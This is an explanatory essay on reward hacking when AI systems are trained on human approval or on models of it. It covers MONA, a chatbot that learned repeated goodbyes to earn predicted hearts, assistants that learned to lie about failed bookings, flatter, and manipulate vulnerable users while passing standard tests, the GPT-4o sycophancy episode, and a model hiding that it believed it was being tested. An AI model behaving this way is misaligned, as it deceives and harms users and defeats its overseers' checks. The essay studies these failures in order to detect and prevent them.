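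An overseer who ignores outcomes can reward only what they can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a Go program whose move in a 2016 match experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. MONA would probably not have taught it that move. But MONA needn't be as limited as imitation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer correctly estimates how well an expert would do after each action, an agent that fully optimizes this estimate earns at least as much reward as a perfect copy of the expert. The agent can improve on each of the expert's choices, as long as the improvement would show in the expert's future results. In 2025 they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose exploits developers could still detect and fix.

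These results depend on good foresight, which a learned overseer may lack. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this in the grid with the camera. Two simple classifiers predicted whether an action belonged to the intended behavior or to the exploit, and the reward was the difference between their predictions.

| Training | Blocked the camera | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
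| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The learned overseer may look safe partly because its agent failed at the task in most episodes, and an agent that can't push one box into a hole is unlikely to push in two. Heath trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. Longer training might produce either the intended behavior or the exploit. The classifiers also learned from examples of the exploit, which a developer wouldn't have if nobody had noticed it. Heath concludes that learned approval brings the oversight problem back in another form.

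### When the lost performance is worth it

In work like the job seeker's, restricting how far ahead the agent optimizes probably offers the most protection for the least loss of performance. An adviser can usually see why a good letter or a well-timed question will help, so the assistant loses little by giving up strategies that no adviser would understand, and it no longer has a reason to spend months changing the user. With perfect approval, the agent in the grid gave up the exploit and almost nothing else.

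A mild limit on the search within each reply also keeps most of the score gain. Choosing from the top tenth of human-like letters captures about two-thirds of the gain from choosing from the top hundredth, with a tenth of the maximum expected harm. This limits the odd text but not the flattery. To reduce flattery, the developer needs a judge who doesn't overrate it, or a model that imitates an adviser who rarely flatters.

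Imitation is a serious limitation when a task requires more than people can do. For proving theorems, a developer can avoid choosing between imitation and predicted approval by rewarding proofs that a program has checked, which requires no human model. A program can't check a business strategy this way. A system that copies a human strategist will miss plans that no strategist would think of, while one that maximizes a modeled strategist's approval will search among plans that the strategist can't reliably judge. A larger q or a stronger KL penalty reduces the risk of exploiting those unreliable judgments, but only by giving up some of the ability that makes the system useful.

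## Whether exploiting a model is easier to notice than manipulating a person

Limiting an agent's search makes exploits rarer, but the developer still has to find those that remain. The critics' fifth premise is that the new exploit is no easier to notice than the manipulation it replaces. If that premise is false, replacing the human judge with a model can help even when an exploit remains, because the developer can fix the error before it reaches many users.

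### What an untouched judge can detect

In the earlier example of four answers, suppose a held-out judge scores the winning answer. This judge has the tastes the live judge had before the agent changed them.

| Who gives the reward | Winning answer | Its score | Held-out judge's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live judge | Judge-changing | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Imperfect model | Odd text | 8 | 1 | 7 |
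| Perfect model | Flattering | 7 | 7 | **0** |

The gap in the first row is the influence error, and the gap in the second is the model-only error. The held-out judge exposes both about equally well. The third row has no gap because the held-out judge overrates flattery too. A developer who replaces the live judge with a perfect model therefore gets an exploit that is less harmful but harder to detect than the old one.

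A suitable held-out judge is easier to find for a human model, because the developer can ask the person the model is supposed to predict. If the model gives a letter 8 and the job seeker gives it 1, the model is wrong. When the job seeker is the live judge, the best person to ask is the one the assistant may have changed. Another job seeker can rate the letter, but if one gives it 8 and the other 5, they may have different tastes. Randomly assigning many users to different assistants averages out those tastes and shows the average influence, but not which users changed. The developer could also compare the job seeker's later ratings with those from the first week, but the job seeker may have learned something useful since then, such as that employers skim.

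Judges whom an assistant hasn't influenced also become harder to find when the assistant is popular. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in April 2025. A recruiter who has never used such an assistant may still have read hundreds of letters it wrote and come to expect their style.

Any held-out judge has to see what the trained agent now produces. The scorer for the drawer-opening robot passed its held-out comparisons but still failed, because those comparisons didn't resemble the planner's proposals.

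The developer can also replay an episode with a model by giving a suspicious letter to the same reward model again, removing one sentence at a time, and finding the sentence that raised the score. The developer can't return the job seeker to the first week and try a different reply. Disagreement among several models can suggest which letters to examine first, though only for errors that the models don't share.

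### An exploit that looked strange

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an exploit of a model of human users in a real product. Users of Meta's chatbot can leave a heart on a reply, which they do about once in 1,000 messages. The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict these hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot that nobody had optimized for hearts, the model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in real users' hearts.

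They then added the model's score to a reward for helpfulness and safety, weighting it differently in each of three chatbots. Users got one of the three at random, and each chatbot answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in real users' hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
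| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, for example to a user who was typing gibberish. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye because the model had learned this association.

The researchers found the fault by reading these conversations, where anyone could see it. But a developer who watched only the hearts would have released the worst version. Han and colleagues don't report whether the goodbyes themselves earned hearts. The chatbots also became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, so the change in tone may explain much of the increase.

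The two chatbots trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. A reader would hardly notice this from a single reply, and someone had to count the questions to find it. Han and colleagues warn that reading examples doesn't scale and misses subtler changes. The lists and overlong summaries that ensembles rewarded would also have looked normal individually. Model-only error is therefore easy to see when it produces something like a repeated goodbye, but not when it exaggerates an ordinary habit.

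### Manipulation that its targets approve of

A person who notices a bad answer can complain, but someone who has been successfully manipulated is less likely to. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations in which an AI system might undermine the user's judgment. Among the conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall. In Li and Yin's experiment, people rated manipulated explanations about as highly as ordinary ones.

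The training experiment by Williams and colleagues shows how well this kind of behavior can stay hidden. Besides the therapy chats described earlier, they trained a small language model on simulated users' approval in three other settings:

- **Booking.** The assistant tried to book a ticket or a table, but the booking tool failed, and the user couldn't see the error. The assistant learned to claim success or to talk the user out of booking.
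- **Advice.** Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The assistant learned to leave out the bad consequences, and more users went ahead.
- **Politics.** The assistant learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

Before training, the model almost always behaved properly, except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. Models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed it too.

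Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and toxicity often found no change after training. When only 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy chats, even when the examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data. This made the remaining harm harder to detect with these tests.

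Harm to a small share of users barely changes an average score. If the assistant's answers to the 2% of users who are vulnerable are six points worse, the average falls by only 0.12 points. Reading individual conversations works better. If every conversation with a vulnerable user shows the problem, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. The sampled conversations have to resemble those in training, because others may lack the cues that set off the behavior. The developer can draw such a sample, but an outside evaluator usually can't.

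The reader also has to recognize the problem. Williams and colleagues had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to discourage users from booking instead. Carroll, one of the paper's two lead authors, gives an example in the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*. When a user wanted tickets to an international film festival, the assistant suggested that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring. A user would eventually have discovered a false booking, but might never suspect this advice. Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because removing one form of manipulation leaves the incentive for the next.

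No real users took part in the experiment. The researchers scripted the vulnerable users and knew who they were, which made the targeting much easier to discover than it would be in a product. They could also show the trained model two users who differed only in their described character and compare the replies. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce selective manipulation that common tests miss, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real people.

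### The update that users complained about

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows that people sometimes notice and complain. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it found no clear problem in its tests before release. According to OpenAI's postmortem, offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users also liked the new version in a trial that covered ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

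The expert testers who had doubts about the update had spent a lot of time with earlier models and knew the company's written standard for how a model should behave, which discourages flattery. But sycophancy wasn't an explicit part of their testing, and some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Events moved quickly once the release began:

| Date in April 2025 | What happened |
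|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | The release began |
| Friday 25 | The release was complete |
| Sunday 27 | OpenAI concluded that the behavior was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions that night |
| Monday 28 | OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day |

Users had complained about the flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes one of the more serious examples, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger and received them.

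The case is evidence that people can notice when a system exploits human approval. But this exploit was unusually easy to notice, because a very large number of people saw the model's personality change within two days and many remembered the old one. Users would see no such contrast if an assistant grew warmer over three months, and if it manipulated only 2% of them, the other 98% would have nothing to complain about.

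The OpenAI case is also not a clean example of a manipulated live judge. OpenAI didn't explain how it turned the ratings into a reward, and it may have trained a model on them, as Meta did with hearts. The users in the trial also seem to have liked the flattery from the start, which suggests shared error more than a gradual change in their tastes. Another group of ordinary users might have approved of the model too. The testers did better because they judged the model against a standard instead of by how much they enjoyed it. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and block a release over behavior problems, even when user trials look good.

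### Who is harmed before anyone notices

When real users' approval is the reward, an agent has to manipulate some of them to learn manipulation. By the time the developer has ratings that could reveal the problem, the job seeker already depends on praise. An agent that trains against a model can make its mistakes without affecting any users. If someone reads its outputs before release, an exploit like the repeated goodbyes wastes only the training.

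This advantage disappears if the exploit passes the checks before release. An agent that has practiced against an accurate model can have a well-developed trick ready for its first real user, as the adversaries in the choice games did, and can use it on everyone at once. Training on live approval at least spreads the harm over time, which gives the earliest users a chance to object. Releasing the agent to a small random group first can give a developer some of that warning. The GPT-4o trial shows that asking the group whether they like the agent isn't enough. For the job seeker's assistant, the developer would compare how many interviews the group gets with how many people using the old version get.

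Exploiting a model of a human judge is therefore easier to notice than manipulating a person when the exploit relies on errors that only the model makes and someone looks at the outputs before release. The critics' fifth premise mostly holds for exploits that rely on errors the model shares with people.

### Reading the agent's internal activity

A developer can also look for signs of an exploit in the agent's internal activity. In principle, this could expose even shared error, because that activity may still reflect a failed submission that the agent left out of its report.

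The simplest check is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. When Williams and colleagues did this with a model trained on therapy chats, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and often wrote that it was willing to manipulate or deceive the user for the user's own good. A person reading this would have been alarmed, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer. Here, training on approval seems to have distorted the reasoning as well as the replies.

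Written reasoning may also become less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which is one reason an Anthropic team that studies models' inner workings has turned to more immediate safety work. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

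Newer tools, such as the one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), try to translate the internal activity itself into words. One network turns a snapshot of a model's activity into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the snapshot from it. The researchers train the two networks together to make the rebuilt snapshot match the original. This requires the description to carry information about the activity, but it doesn't directly reward descriptions that are truthful or easy to understand. In their tests, the descriptions still became more informative during training.

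Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The tool can also reveal what a model has inferred about a user, such as their occupation. A developer worried about targeting could check whether an assistant treats users differently once it has inferred that they are easily led. The inference alone wouldn't prove targeting, because a considerate assistant might make it too.

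Lindsey writes that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect internal activity. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. Flattery may be especially hard to find with these tools, because an assistant that has acquired a habit of warmth need not represent anything as false, whereas one that lies about a booking may represent somewhere that the booking failed.

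These tools examine the agent, so they work in much the same way whether a human judge or a model gave the reward. They make both kinds of exploit easier to find and give neither arrangement much of an advantage.

### Repairing the model with fresh labels

Once a developer knows that a frozen model overrates some kind of output, they can have people judge examples of it and retrain the model on those verdicts. This is normal practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook account, says that developers using RLHF in production repeatedly update the preference data and the reward models.

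New human labels correct errors that only the model makes, such as the high score for the odd text. They don't correct people's own preference for flattery, and neither does a larger model.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) measured how many labels such repairs need. They trained a small language model to write short stories and a somewhat stronger one to plan AI safety experiments. A much stronger model played the human expert, commenting in detail on each piece of work and scoring it. Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 verdicts, and the resulting improvement counted as a full gain. They then trained against a cheaper proxy judge, which they updated periodically with the expert's verdicts on the latest work from the model being trained.

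| How the proxy judge was updated | Share of the full gain, stories | Share of the full gain, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all, stopping at the best point | 8% | 39% |
| New grading instructions based on the expert's comments | up to 35%, with 1/50 of the verdicts | about 35%, with 1/30 |
| Light retraining on the expert's comments | about 80%, with as few as 1/20 | 100%, with 1/10 |
| Heavy retraining on the expert's comments | 100%, with 1/3 | 100% |

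For the stories, the retraining that used the fewest verdicts started with 3,000 and added 1,500 after every 500 training steps. The total was roughly 7,500, a twentieth of the full number. If a person needed ten minutes to read and comment on each story, that would take 1,250 hours of work, which a company could afford but a small research group might not.

The expert's comments were much more useful to the proxy than the scores. A proxy that learned only from the scores was overoptimized within 200 steps of every update, even with as many verdicts as the heavy retraining used. One that learned only from the comments did as well as one that also saw the scores. In a comment, unlike a score, the expert can explain why a letter is bad, for example that it flatters the employer and never mentions the applicant's experience.

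Overoptimization also needs to be noticed early. Ye and Benton found it hard to reverse, so in the experiments with new grading instructions they used 100 verdicts at a time to check whether quality had begun to fall. Measuring how well the proxy agreed with the expert took about 1,000 verdicts, and even a positive correlation didn't guarantee that further training would help.

They ran each method only once or twice, and their expert was a language model, which couldn't get tired, grow fond of a style or come to depend on the policy's work. The results therefore show how many verdicts can be enough to repair a proxy when the judge stays the same, but a real person's judgment may change.

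### Keeping the people who label out of reach

Fresh labels partly reopen the route that the human model was meant to close:

letter → changed labeler → next round's labels → updated model → later rewards

If the developer freezes the model during each round and gives no credit for rewards in later rounds, a letter gets no extra reward for changing the person who labels it. Changing the labelers can still do harm, through the same loop that made the job seeker dependent on praise. Labelers who read warm letters every week may come to expect warmth, the next model will then reward it more, and the letters will grow warmer still.

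One alternative requires no new labels. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann and Ishida (2025) retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, but give more weight to those that resemble what the policy now writes. No human judge sees the new outputs, and in tests on summaries and chatbot answers this led to better policies than standard methods. But reweighting can't supply judgments about kinds of output that nobody compared, such as a letter written as a comic strip.

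When the developer needs new labels, it can limit each labeler's exposure by rotating the panel. If a round needs 1,500 verdicts and each labeler gives 20, the developer needs 75 labelers, who can then stay away for a year. They should read letters or transcripts without talking to the assistant. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the labeler who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on labelers in general. Labelers who chat with it reveal things about themselves that it can use.

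The developer can also check whether the labelers are changing by having every panel rate the same 50 letters from before training began. If the ratings of those letters drift from one round to the next, either the people have changed or the panels differ in their tastes. Either way, the new labels aren't directly comparable with the old ones. A separate panel, whose verdicts are kept out of training, should assess the finished assistant. Otherwise the assistant would eventually learn to please that panel too.

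Rotating labelers doesn't help with weaknesses that nearly everyone has. Carroll notes that these can't be hidden from a model, because it will learn about them from the feedback. Seventy-five new job seekers will like praise about as much as the last 75 did, and none of them can tell from a log whether an application arrived. The developer needs some labelers with different knowledge, such as recruiters, and some with access to evidence that the assistant didn't write. Even these labelers see only letters and transcripts, so someone has to follow the users themselves to learn whether the assistant has made them dependent over several months.
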